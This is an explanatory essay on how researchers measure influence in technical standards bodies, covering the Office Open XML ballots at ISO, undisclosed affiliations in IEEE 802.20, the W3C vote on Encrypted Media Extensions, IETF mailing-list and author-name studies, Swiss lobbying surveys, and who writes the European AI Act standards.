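Suppose 24 P-members vote on an ISO draft, 16 for and 8 against, and 12 other national bodies all vote in favour. The draft passes, because exactly two-thirds of the P-members approve and eight of the 36 votes (22%) are negative. Each of the 16 P-members in favour is pivotal, since 15 out of 24 would be too few. None of the eight opponents is pivotal, because the draft would still pass if any one of them switched. None of the 12 other bodies is individually pivotal either. If one of them switched, a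 quarter of the votes would be negative, which the rule allows, but the draft would fail if two did.

Opponents who are outvoted can still change a draft. Suppose three of a draft's eight opponents write that they would vote yes if the committee replaced a particular safety test. If the draft has only just enough votes to pass, the committee may accept the new test to gain a margin in the final vote. The original tally would still list all three on the losing side, although they had changed part of the standard. A voting record can therefore show who could have changed whether a draft passed, but researchers need the comments and successive drafts to find out who changed its text.

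### The two votes on Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Microsoft gave the specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which adopted it as a standard and submitted it to a joint committee of ISO and the IEC in December 2006. Ecma used a "fast track" procedure, in which national bodies vote on a finished text without going through the drafting stages. The text was about 6,000 pages long. Opponents included IBM, Google, Sun Microsystems and open-source groups.

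The draft failed its first ballot, as ISO announced in a release reproduced in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). National bodies then met in Geneva to settle their comments and had 30 days to change their votes. ISO (2008) announced that the draft had passed.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
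| Negative votes, all members | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | No more than a quarter |

In 2007 the draft would have met the second condition if one country had switched from no to yes, but meeting the first would have taken five switches. No single country's vote decided the result in 2008. The draft would still have passed if two P-members had switched from yes to no, but not if three had. ISO leaves abstentions out of the count, so the draft would also have failed if five of the nine P-members that abstained in 2008 had voted no.

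Critics paid most attention to eleven national bodies that had upgraded from observers to P-members shortly before the first ballot closed. Andrew Updegrove, a standards lawyer who opposed the format, tracked them on his blog. In *P Country Upgrades Continue*, he noted that the subcommittee for document formats had grown from 23 members to 48 in eight months. According to his *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, nine of the eleven voted for the format, one abstained and one voted against. Eight of them did not vote in a later ballot on a different matter.

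Rick Jelliffe, an XML specialist, replied in the comments that many slightly older members had behaved the same way. He found 11 that had joined in the previous year or so and had never voted on any other draft. They split five to five on Office Open XML, with one abstention. The newcomers' failure to vote on other drafts suggests that they joined for a single vote, but it does not show who, if anyone, persuaded them.

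Without the eleven newcomers, 8 of 22 P-members (36%) would have voted yes in 2007, and the Office Open XML draft would have failed by a wider margin. The country list in BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* allows the same recount for 2008. Eight of the eleven voted in favour, two voted against and one abstained. The remaining P-members voted 16 to 6 in favour (73%), so the draft would still have passed. This assumes that the newcomers did not affect how other countries voted.

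The seven P-members that switched from no to yes on OOXML together decided the outcome. According to Updegrove's running tallies in *OOXML has been adopted* and *OOXML is Approved*, they included the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Norway was the seventh. If all seven had stayed opposed, support would have remained at 53%.

ISO attributed the switched votes to changes made in response to comments. But in Norway, the national body's administrators changed the vote from no to yes against the wishes of most of its technical committee, which had grown from six or seven members to 30 during the dispute. BetaNews calculated that annulling Norway's vote would have left support at 74%, so that vote alone did not decide the outcome.

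Computerworld's *Critics* reported that a Microsoft employee had sent an email that appeared to promise compensation to business partners who joined the Swedish committee and voted yes. Microsoft said the employee had acted against company policy. The Swedish standards body then invalidated its vote because one company had voted more than once.

Even an honest vote can be ambiguous, because two countries with identical reservations could vote on opposite sides. NIST, the US government's standards agency, explained that under the ballot guidelines, countries should record conditional approval as "disapprove, with comments". NIST wanted the United States to do this, but the American committee could not agree, and the United States voted "approve, with comments".

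### Handling 3,522 comments in five days

Ecma grouped the 3,522 comments from the first ballot into 1,027 issues, wrote a response to each and proposed a change to the text in 873 cases. MSDN's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting* (2008), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, reports that the Geneva meeting accepted 1,014 of these responses and "deeply discussed" 189 of them. But according to the resolutions listed in the post, delegates accepted 126 editorial responses together without discussing them individually. That leaves 63 of the 189, or about 6% of all 1,027 responses, that delegates could have discussed individually.

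Delegates voted by paper ballot on the responses they had not discussed. Each delegation could vote on any response it cared about and set a default vote for the others. In *Showdown in Geneva*, Updegrove reported that six delegations chose "approve" as their default, four chose "disapprove", 18 abstained and four refused to register a vote. Only yes and no votes counted, so the defaults favoured approval by six to four. Supporters could truthfully report that the meeting had accepted nearly 99% of the responses, and opponents that only six of 32 delegations had endorsed the undiscussed ones as a whole. Alex Brown, the meeting's convener, defended the bulk vote in an interview for Lai's *ISO officials, others dispute Open XML meeting flawed* (2008).

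Some comments clearly changed the standard. The Microsoft post matches each resolution to the country that raised the comment, so readers can compare what countries obtained with how they voted.

| Country | 2007 vote | What it obtained in Geneva | 2008 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, with comments | Dates stored in an international format | Yes |
| Canada | No | An annex of accessibility guidelines | No |
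| Czech Republic | No | Standard codes for languages | Yes |
| Malaysia | Abstained | A corrected rounding function | Abstained |
| Norway | No | A list of the Office versions covered, but not its broader wording on scope | Yes |

Canada voted against the standard twice but still improved it for disabled users. Germany, which had supported the draft from the start, got the date format it wanted. A researcher who measured success by votes would count Canada as a loser and might not notice that Germany had asked for anything. Credit for the date format is still difficult to assign, because 33 national bodies had asked for it.

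The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Open XML. The appeals failed because they lacked support on the ISO and IEC technical boards, according to an ISO release on ThomasNet, *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*.

### Hidden affiliations in IEEE 802.20

In the Office Open XML ballots, everyone knew which country had cast each vote. In the IEEE 802.20 working group, which was writing a mobile broadband standard, members voted as individuals, but some had not fully disclosed whom they worked for.

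According to Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE*, members of the 802.20 group from Intel and Motorola filed appeals alleging that consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm, and the group's chair acknowledged being a Qualcomm consultant. Intel and Motorola supported a competing technology, Mobile WiMAX. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reported that Qualcomm accused them of stalling, while Motorola replied that it wanted the group to follow IEEE's procedures.

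In May 2006 Mills, who chaired the IEEE-SA Standards Board, warned participants in the 802.20 group that disclosures of affiliation had been "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated (Mills, 2006). The following month he announced the group's suspension in *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006), citing repeated appeals in an unusually contentious group and a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency and "possible 'dominance'".

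The board replaced all the group's officers that September, Government Technology reported. IEEE also broadened its definition of an affiliation to cover anyone who paid for or sponsored a member's participation. Its *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) addressed both sides' complaints by defining domination to include deliberately blocking a standard as well as forcing one through.

In July 2007 the IEEE 802 committee members overseeing the group gave each company or other entity a single vote. This can change a result. Suppose 40 people vote on a draft, 30 for and 10 against, which is exactly the 75% that an IEEE 802 draft needs. If one company pays 16 of the people in favour and each of the others has a different employer, counting by entity gives 15 to 10, or 60%, and the draft fails. A researcher who had believed the 16 when they said they were independent would have recorded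 broad independent support.

Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20* reported that the group accepted the draft under the new rule and sent it to a ballot. At the July meeting, 49 people had voted or abstained on a motion about the minutes, according to the minutes in IEEE (2007). The ballot on the draft, reported in later minutes by IEEE (2007), drew only 19 responses: 10 yes, 4 no and 5 abstentions. The approval rate was 9 out of 12, exactly 75%, without the late or invalid ballots, and 10 out of 14, or 71%, with them. At a 75% threshold, whether those two ballots counted would have decided the result.

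The group also agreed to accept the comments on those ballots, so the disputed voters could still affect the text. It had 1,785 comments to work through, 818 of them technical.

One vote per entity also required someone to decide what counted as an entity. Gilb's *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* points out that the overseers had grouped various individuals into single votes, so the group was voting by blocs. After IEEE approved the standard, the overseers voted 9 to 0 to end the arrangement (Gilb, *Ballot results, UC-EC motion to return 802.20 to normal operation*). These records show that IEEE was worried enough about undisclosed affiliations to change how it counted votes. They do not include a recount of the earlier votes, so they cannot show whether the alleged Qualcomm bloc ever changed an outcome.

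### The W3C vote on Encrypted Media Extensions

The W3C rarely asks all its members to vote on a technical decision, but it did in 2017 for Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). This browser feature lets websites play encrypted video using digital rights management (DRM) software, which restricts copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had joined the W3C, led the opposition.

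EFF's main concern was laws such as Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restrict bypassing DRM even for some otherwise lawful purposes. EFF argued that companies could use these laws to threaten security researchers who found flaws in the software, or developers who adapted videos for disabled people, for example by detecting flashing images that might trigger a seizure. It asked W3C members to sign a covenant promising not to sue people who bypassed DRM for lawful reasons. Some accessibility organisations supported the idea. The W3C said EME did not prevent captions or audio descriptions from working.

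Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, overruled the formal objections to EME in July 2017. The W3C Council now rules on such objections. EFF gathered enough support from other members to appeal, the first such appeal in the consortium's history. In September, 108 members voted to uphold the decision, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME as a standard, and EFF resigned.

To reverse the result, 26 members would have had to switch from yes to no, or 52 members that did not vote would have had to vote no. The W3C had more than 400 members, and most of them took no position, so neither the 58% in favour nor the 31% against represents the membership as a whole.

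The vote could not have added the covenant to the standard, because members were choosing whether to uphold a decision to publish a finished text. The covenant was a promise about lawsuits that would have accompanied that text. The published standard did include user protections that earlier review had helped shape, such as limits on using DRM identifiers to track people across websites. The W3C also worked on voluntary guidelines for how companies deal with security researchers. EFF lost on its main demand, but a study of the September vote alone would miss the changes that reviewers secured earlier.

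Large companies can lose objections too. In 2022 the Director overruled formal objections by Google, Apple and Mozilla to the W3C's standard for decentralised identifiers, which identify people without a central registry. Unlike a ballot, each of these rulings came with reasons, which researchers can examine as they would an American agency's response to comments.

### Patterns across contested decisions

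Finding out which kinds of participant usually win requires looking at more than one dispute. *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (Weiss and Sirbu, 1990) used data from committee participants to study choices between competing technologies. A technology was more likely to win if larger companies supported it and if its supporters submitted more written contributions. Technologies whose sponsors gave more weight to market factors than to technical ones also did better.

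The result on contributions resembles what happened with ISO 26000, where industry wrote the most comments and got the most text accepted. In both cases, success may lead to more writing as well as result from it. A company has more reason to write papers for a proposal that is already gaining support, and large companies may back a technology because customers are likely to choose it anyway.

Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2014), in *Do Ties Really Bind?*, studied how companies voted in INCITS, the committee that settled the American position on Office Open XML. Companies at the centre of networks for sharing technical knowledge were more likely to oppose a standard, while those at the centre of commercial networks were less likely to. This helps explain who votes no, but does not show whether those votes changed the standard.

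Studies of this kind need disagreement, which standards bodies try to resolve before anyone votes. In Geneva, delegates approved the paper ballot by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. The meeting spent half a day on the matter and failed to agree on four other versions, including proposals to accept or reject all the remaining responses at once, so the tally alone makes it look less controversial than it was.

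Most outside stakeholders are also missing from the tallies. In the final American vote on Office Open XML, NIST was one of 11 members that voted yes, and four voted no (NIST 2008). Together, they decided one of the 32 P-member votes that counted internationally. A consumer group without a seat on its national committee had no vote at either level. EFF could vote at the W3C only while it was a member, and it lost its vote when it resigned.

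## Mailing lists and a natural experiment at the IETF

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus, so there are no vote tallies to study, but the IETF archives almost everything else. According to the IETF, 4,457 people sent 143,903 messages to its mailing lists in 2025. That year it also received 3,274 drafts and published 208 RFCs, the numbered documents that contain its standards and other technical advice. Researchers use these records to work out who is central to the discussion and whose drafts succeed. Most of their results are correlations, but two researchers came much closer to showing cause and effect by using a clerical shortcut.

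### Working out who sent what

*Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the email archive held about three million messages from almost 1,400 lists by March 2026. A separate database, the Datatracker, records drafts, authors, working groups and meetings. Researchers have to match people across the two, because the same engineer may use several email addresses and versions of a name.

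Khare, Karan and colleagues, in *The Web We Weave* (2022), collected 2.1 million emails sent from 56,733 addresses between 2000 and 2019. They matched the addresses to people in the Datatracker with a method from *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021), which gave 44,741 people. The matching can count one engineer as two less active people if it fails to connect her work and private addresses, or count two engineers with the same name as one very active person.

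Employers are harder to identify. Perkins and colleagues counted 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in the Datatracker, which records affiliations only at certain moments, such as when someone submits a draft. Where the Datatracker listed no affiliation, Khare and colleagues used the domain of the author's email address, or the author's name if the address was a generic one such as Gmail. A consultant who wrote from a Gmail address on behalf of a large company could therefore look independent, which is the problem IEEE had in its 802.20 group.

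*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covered 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. It had an affiliation for only 30,096 of those people (41%), according to the slides from their talk.

Many of the others probably wrote very little. In a 2021 post on the blog of Sodestream, a British research project on the IETF, Khare reported that 83% of users had sent only one or two emails, some of them spam. He excluded these users, which makes sense for a study of how long people stay. But this also removes outside stakeholders who write to a list once to object to a draft that would affect them.

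### Centrality as a stand-in for influence

Khare and colleagues drew a network in which two people have a link if one replied to the other on a public list within a five-year period. It contained 22,138 people, about half of those they had identified. They then ranked people by betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others:

centrality = sum over all pairs of other people of (shortest routes through this person / all shortest routes between the pair)

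Suppose Ana and Ben work on security and email each other, Dev and Eva work on routing and email each other, and Cleo emails all four. The four people other than Cleo form six pairs. Two pairs have a direct link, and the shortest route between the people in each of the other four pairs runs through Cleo, so she scores 4 and everyone else scores 0.

By this measure, the most central 10% of participants sent 43.75% of the emails. They also wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. The network has become less dependent on them over time. In 2000–2004, removing about the top 5% would have cut the largest connected group of participants by more than half. By 2015–2019, that would have required removing the top 15%.

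These figures show that activity is concentrated, but not that central people get their way. Ana might have written the one email that persuaded Ben to rewrite his draft, and she would still score 0. Cleo might have earned her score by reminding people about deadlines. This is a realistic worry, because Karan (2023) notes that working group chairs send many emails to start discussions and assign reviews. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (Barnes et al., 2023) reports that chairs make up 6–10% of active participants and that the area directors above them use the lists even more.

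Holding office also raises a person's centrality. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of chairs were already among the most central 20% in the year before their appointment, and that their centrality rose further in the year after. So a high score may reflect the office as well as whatever led to the appointment.

The ranking also depends on the formula. Khare and colleagues tried eigenvector centrality, which gives people high scores for links to well-connected people. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.72. They considered this strong enough to use only one measure, though at 0.51 a fair number of people would be influential by one formula but not the other.

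### Predicting which drafts a group adopts

Anyone may submit a draft, but a working group normally has to adopt it before it can become a standard. Khare and colleagues tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts working groups had adopted. The groups had adopted 17% of them. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to most of the drafts and tested it on a fifth they had held back.

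They scored each version of the model by its AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen adopted draft above a randomly chosen draft that no group adopted. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | 0.605 |
| Authors' centrality | 0.655 |
| Share of authors among the most central 10% and 20% | 0.663 |
| Words in the emails about the draft | 0.681 |
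| Everything except the words | 0.692 |
| Everything | 0.744 |

Centrality therefore helps, but a model that uses it alone picks the right draft only about two times in three. A model that uses the words in the emails does slightly better, perhaps because people on the list were already saying whether they liked the draft.

In Khare and colleagues' model, the centrality of a draft's most central author had one of the largest weights, at 0.169. If that author's centrality were one standard deviation higher, the odds of adoption would be 18% higher (e^0.169 = 1.18), which would raise a 17% chance to about 19.5%. Having an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper was also associated with adoption, while having one from China Mobile was associated with rejection.

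They concluded that central authors and prominent employers increase a draft's chances, but the data show only a correlation. Experienced engineers may write better drafts and know better what a group wants. Cisco makes much of the equipment that carries internet traffic, so its engineers may propose things that other companies need anyway. Chairs judge whether a group agrees to adopt a draft, and most chairs are themselves central. Any of these explanations would produce a positive weight even if nobody favored a draft because of who wrote it.

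### Which countries and employers take part

Winzen and Weyrauch studied attendance at 27 IETF meetings from 2008 to 2017 in *Leaders and participation in transnational internet governance*. They identified the organisation behind 31,899 attendances, from 144 countries. They assigned each person to the country of the parent company's headquarters, so an engineer from Google Japan counted as American. At an average meeting, there were more Americans than people from the next seven countries combined. A country's attendance in July 2008 accounted for about 90% of the variation in attendance at the 26 later meetings.

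Their explanation is that IETF leaders tell people in their own networks how to take part effectively. In 2019, 60% of the 242 working group chairs came from American organisations. Countries with at least five chairs tended to send 15 to 20 more people to each meeting, after adjusting for factors such as technology exports and distance. When Winzen and Weyrauch gave each country its own baseline, the link was no longer consistent, which they attribute to the distribution of chairs having changed so little. They do not make strong causal claims. Chairs are chosen from participants, so countries with many participants would have more chairs even if the chairs recruited nobody.

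Winzen and Weyrauch also compared attendance with authorship of 3,308 RFCs. Even with the United States excluded, attendance accounted for 70–80% of the differences between countries in authorship. However, engineers who plan to publish an RFC already have reason to attend. Winzen and Weyrauch also acknowledge that writing a document is not the same as influencing a decision.

Zhang and colleagues found a gradual shift from North American organisations towards European and Asian ones, but Winzen and Weyrauch found that the American lead in attendance had grown. Both could be right, since Zhang and colleagues covered a longer period and included emails and drafts. Concentration among organisations has stayed roughly the same while the number of individuals has fallen.

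Zhang and colleagues also looked at people who changed affiliation. After the change, their output rose briefly and they were more likely to publish an RFC, although publication took longer. Following the same people through a change is more informative than comparing employees of different companies, who may differ in many other ways. But people do not change jobs at random. A company might hire an engineer because it wants a promising draft to succeed, in which case the draft's prospects explain the new job.

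### When busy staff left out the famous names

An ideal test of whether a well-known name helps a draft would take two similar drafts by similar people and hide the names on one of them. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found that IETF staff had accidentally done something close to this.

Whenever someone submitted a draft, the IETF's secretariat emailed an announcement with the title, authors and abstract to a public list. Clerical staff typed in the details. As submissions grew, staff who were short of time began to shorten author lists to "et al." or leave names out. This happened mostly in the rush before the IETF's three yearly meetings. In July 2003, for example, one announcement named only the first of four authors, and one of the three left out was a working group chair. Readers could still find every name on the front page of the draft.

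Simcoe and Waguespack studied 3,719 drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. Only 6.9% became RFCs. They treated any author who had ever chaired a working group as high-status. In 127 cases the announcement hid the high-status author's name.

Comparing hidden chairs with visible ones would not be enough, because drafts from the pre-meeting rush may have been less polished or had more competition for readers. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore used drafts without a chair to estimate how much worse "et al." drafts did in general, and subtracted that from the drop for drafts with a hidden chair. This is called a difference in differences. Their simplest regression implies these chances of publication:

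| Authors | Names shown | Names hidden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |
| At least one chair | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 points |

Hiding a chair's name therefore led to an extra drop of 6.6 points (11.7 − 5.1). Having a chair as an author gave a 10.1-point advantage when the names were visible, so about two-thirds of that advantage came from showing the name in one email. The published version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters. The comparison resembles Dahl's measure of power.

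Chairs' names seem to have had their effect by attracting attention to drafts. When the announcement hid a chair's name, people discussed the draft on about 0.5 fewer mailing lists (the average was 1.4), and its authors revised it less often. The draft also received fewer replies, but that difference could have been due to chance.

### How solid the estimate is

The result depends on few drafts. For the 127 chairs whose names were missing from the announcements, the regression implies about five publications, compared with about 13 if their names had been shown. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 points.

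The comparison also depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. In the table, drafts without a chair lost fewer points than drafts with a hidden chair, but a larger proportion of their chances (93% against 75%). This problem mostly goes away when Simcoe and Waguespack adjust for meeting dates, the number of authors and other features. The drop for drafts without a chair then shrinks to under three points, while the extra drop for hidden chairs stays at about six.

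The paper also says that it excludes single-author drafts, since these could never get an "et al.", but an appendix indicates that 1,554 of the 3,719 drafts had one author. A separate check used only drafts with two to five authors whose first author was not a chair. The drop from hiding a chair's name was six to nine points, depending on the chair's place in the author list, but the sample was smaller and the estimates were not jointly significant (p = 0.13).

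Readers can also infer several things from an author's name. When Simcoe and Waguespack accounted for both chairmanship and the number of RFCs an author had published, the effect of hiding a chair's name almost disappeared, but the effect of hiding a well-published author's name remained. Readers may have cared more about an author's published work than about whether the author was a chair.

Even with these weaknesses, this is better causal evidence than the email-network correlations. Khare and colleagues could not separate an author's centrality from the quality of the author's drafts. Here, overworked clerks decided which names to hide, with no apparent reason to pick weaker drafts. The main remaining assumption is that the pre-meeting rush did not harm chairs' drafts more than other people's for some unrelated reason.

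### What the experiment says about outsiders

The experiment isolates the effect of attention to status, but it does not test whether an outsider's argument can change a text. The names that disappeared were those of the drafts' own authors, who controlled the wording, and the outcome measured was whether the IETF published the document, not its content. Someone who wrote to a list to ask for a different encryption method would not appear in these data.

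The result may not apply to standards either. Drafts that individuals submit can become RFCs, but only working group drafts can become IETF standards. Simcoe and Waguespack repeated the analysis on 1,326 working group drafts, 47% of which the IETF published, and found no effect from hiding a chair's name. They argue that names matter less once a group has decided a draft deserves attention. That is plausible, but the standard error was 8 points, so the data are also compatible with an effect as large as the one for individual drafts.

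Favouring well-known authors is not necessarily unfair. If chairs' drafts were held to a lower standard, the weakest ones published should be worse than the weakest by other people, and Simcoe and Waguespack looked for signs of this in later citations. Other RFCs cited chairs' work more, patents cited it about equally, and the results for academic articles were mixed. They tentatively concluded that names were a reasonable guide to quality, but warned that citations within the IETF may also favour well-known people.

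A worrying implication for outsiders is that a good proposal from an unknown author may fail because few people read it. A newcomer's comment on someone else's draft might be overlooked for the same reason, but none of these studies tested that.

### Taking part and changing the outcome

In a talk, Perkins (2024) used "influence" as a label for centrality. Two years later, Perkins and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the email network, warned that message counts, authorship and leadership roles do not directly measure influence. They added in their slides that consulting relationships and opaque funding make it hard to know whom a participant represents.

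A person can also take part for years without changing anything. Human rights advocates participate in the IETF, and counting their emails would measure how much they wrote but not whether any protocol protects people better as a result. Large companies can be on the winning side without having affected the outcome. If Cisco sends 50 engineers to argue for a draft that every other company already supports, Cisco's side will win, but it would have won without them.

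A researcher would need process tracing to show that an argument changed a text, following the argument from the email that made it to the next version of the draft. Email alone may not be enough, because some groups now discuss and edit drafts on GitHub, and participants settle some points over meals.

In one dataset that could help with part of this, annotators labelled passages from IETF emails by what each one did, such as asking a question, proposing an action or stating a decision. At least two people labelled each passage. Karan reports that proposals were noticeably more common than decisions, that draft authors stated the most decisions, and that central participants stated more than others. These labels are better evidence than a network score because they at least record who announced a decision, but that person may have been accepting someone else's argument.

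## Interviews, surveys and reconstructed cases

Email archives don't record what people agree in private conversations. To cover these, researchers usually have to ask the people involved, either by surveying hundreds of organisations or by interviewing members of one committee. They can also reconstruct a single decision from interviews, drafts and dates, and test their explanation against alternative explanations.

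### Three measures applied to the same organisations

Studies of influence often disagree, and it is hard to tell whether this is because they use different measures or because they cover different countries and policies. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, avoided this problem by applying three measures to the same organisations. They wrote to 680 organisations that had commented on Swiss energy laws and got usable answers from 312.

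Each organisation rated its own influence from 1 (none) to 6 (very strong) and listed the organisations it considered influential. The researchers counted how often others named each organisation. To measure preference attainment, they used 44 multiple-choice questions from two government consultations, on matters such as car emission limits and the end of nuclear power. They checked whether the bill that parliament passed matched each organisation's answers.

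The organisations also reported how much they spent on politics each year, in seven bands from under 5,000 to over a million Swiss francs.

| Measure | Typical result | Effect of one budget band higher |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated influence | 2.8 out of 6 on average | 0.23 points higher |
| Reputation | More than half got no mentions; one got 118 | About 57% more mentions |
| Preference attainment | 61% of answers matched the bill | Odds of a match about 5% lower |

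Organisations that spent more rated themselves as more influential and were rated so by others, but they were slightly less likely to get what they had asked for. Self-ratings agreed modestly with reputation, but reputation and preference attainment showed no common trend.

The negative result is small, as one step up in political budget would lower a 61% chance of a match to about 60%. It also disappeared when Oeri and colleagues used the number of political staff or the organisation's total budget instead. Even so, data from the same 312 organisations could support a headline that money buys influence or one that it does not.

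Oeri and colleagues suggest that wealthy organisations may have got their way before the first draft, so that parliament's later changes could only hurt them. This does not fully explain the result, because the researchers compared each answer with the final bill, not with the change since the draft. An organisation that had already won in the draft would still score well wherever parliament left the text alone. Another explanation is that organisations spend more when they expect to lose, as Judge-Lord thought public interest groups did with their letter campaigns. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the spending or the expectation of losing came first.

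The preference attainment scores also fail to account for a 2021 referendum in which Swiss voters rejected one of the two bills. An organisation that opposed that bill would still have a low score, because the researchers compared its answers with the text that parliament had passed.

### Why people overstate or understate their influence

Groups have different incentives when they rate their own influence, because some want to impress their members and others want to avoid provoking opponents. These differences can distort the ranking, which would stay the same if every group exaggerated by the same amount. In the Swiss survey, organisations representing business rated themselves about a quarter of a point lower than others with similar budgets. They might have understated their influence for tactical reasons, but they also got fewer of their preferences met, so the lower ratings might be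 accurate.

Respondents can also make honest mistakes. They differ on what counts as "strong influence", and few know what the officials would have done without outside pressure. Asking many people about each organisation reduces the effect of any one person's bias, but favours well-known organisations. For example, a group that appears on television every week may be mentioned more often than one that quietly helped to write the bill.

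Oeri and colleagues found some signs of this. Organisations with larger budgets were more likely to sit on official groups that drafted legislation, and this membership helped to explain why they rated themselves highly but not why others did. Media appearances helped to explain their reputation, though the difference from self-ratings was borderline. The researchers were reassured that self-ratings and reputation broadly agreed, but that agreement is weaker evidence if everyone in Swiss energy policy simply assumes that money brings influence.

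### Who writes the standards for the European AI Act

Both kinds of incentive affect a dispute over who controls the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in schools, workplaces and courts, but leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a system meets the Act's requirements if it complies with a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. The committee writing these standards, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), does not publish its membership, minutes or comment logs.

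Several researchers have therefore relied on interviews. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part and are often frustrated. It also found that the EU AI Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused technical specialists who were under pressure to deliver quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had reported similar barriers for civil society groups in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023).

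Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to count the members of JTC 21 for its report *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others from posts and conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined), 23 were from academia and think tanks (16%), and 13 were from civil society (9%).

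The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the group's list of 143 is incomplete. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 were members, companies and consultancies would have made up between 39% and 68% of the committee, and civil society between 6.5% and 35%, depending on who the other 57 were. The list may also be biased, because consultants, for example, have a commercial reason to mention their role online, although the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who does so.

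The European Commission gave a very different account in February 2026, when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said it had no official statistics, but that a March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group showed that more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still provided the majority.

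These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the non-industry share depends heavily on how consultants are classified. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 of the 143 people (45%) worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would have been 62%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, a problem IEEE also had in its 802.20 group. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many members answered or how they classified themselves.

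### Seats and changes to the text

The membership counts are evidence only of access, and limited evidence at that. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries who supported the same view and turned out to have the same line manager. Civil society is also scarce in the national bodies, which cast the votes. It has two of the 89 members of the British AI committee. The four European organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment may take part but cannot vote.

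Some of these organisations do hold influential positions. The small business organisation runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, but this is attributed influence, reported by people with an interest in believing it. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, was more cautious and said the impact would become clear only after the votes.

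The best-documented dispute over text concerned quality management. According to an expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that the standard covered an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act covers products. The committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The review produced a separate European standard, EN 18286.

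The companies that people described as dominant did not get the text they wanted on a major question, but civil society should not be credited with that result. The Commission, which decides whether a standard gets its legal status, also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it dealt with risks to an organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 might have had to write a different text even if no consumer or union expert had attended. The companies may also have benefited from the dispute, which delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate.

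A researcher could now compare the two published standards passage by passage to see how much of ISO/IEC 42001 survived. Finding out who was responsible for each difference would require the comment logs or dated drafts.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Much of the other work is late. The Commission moved the original deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness are still drafts. Gornet warned that the trustworthiness standard might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements,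 in which case even a group that had many comments accepted would have changed little.

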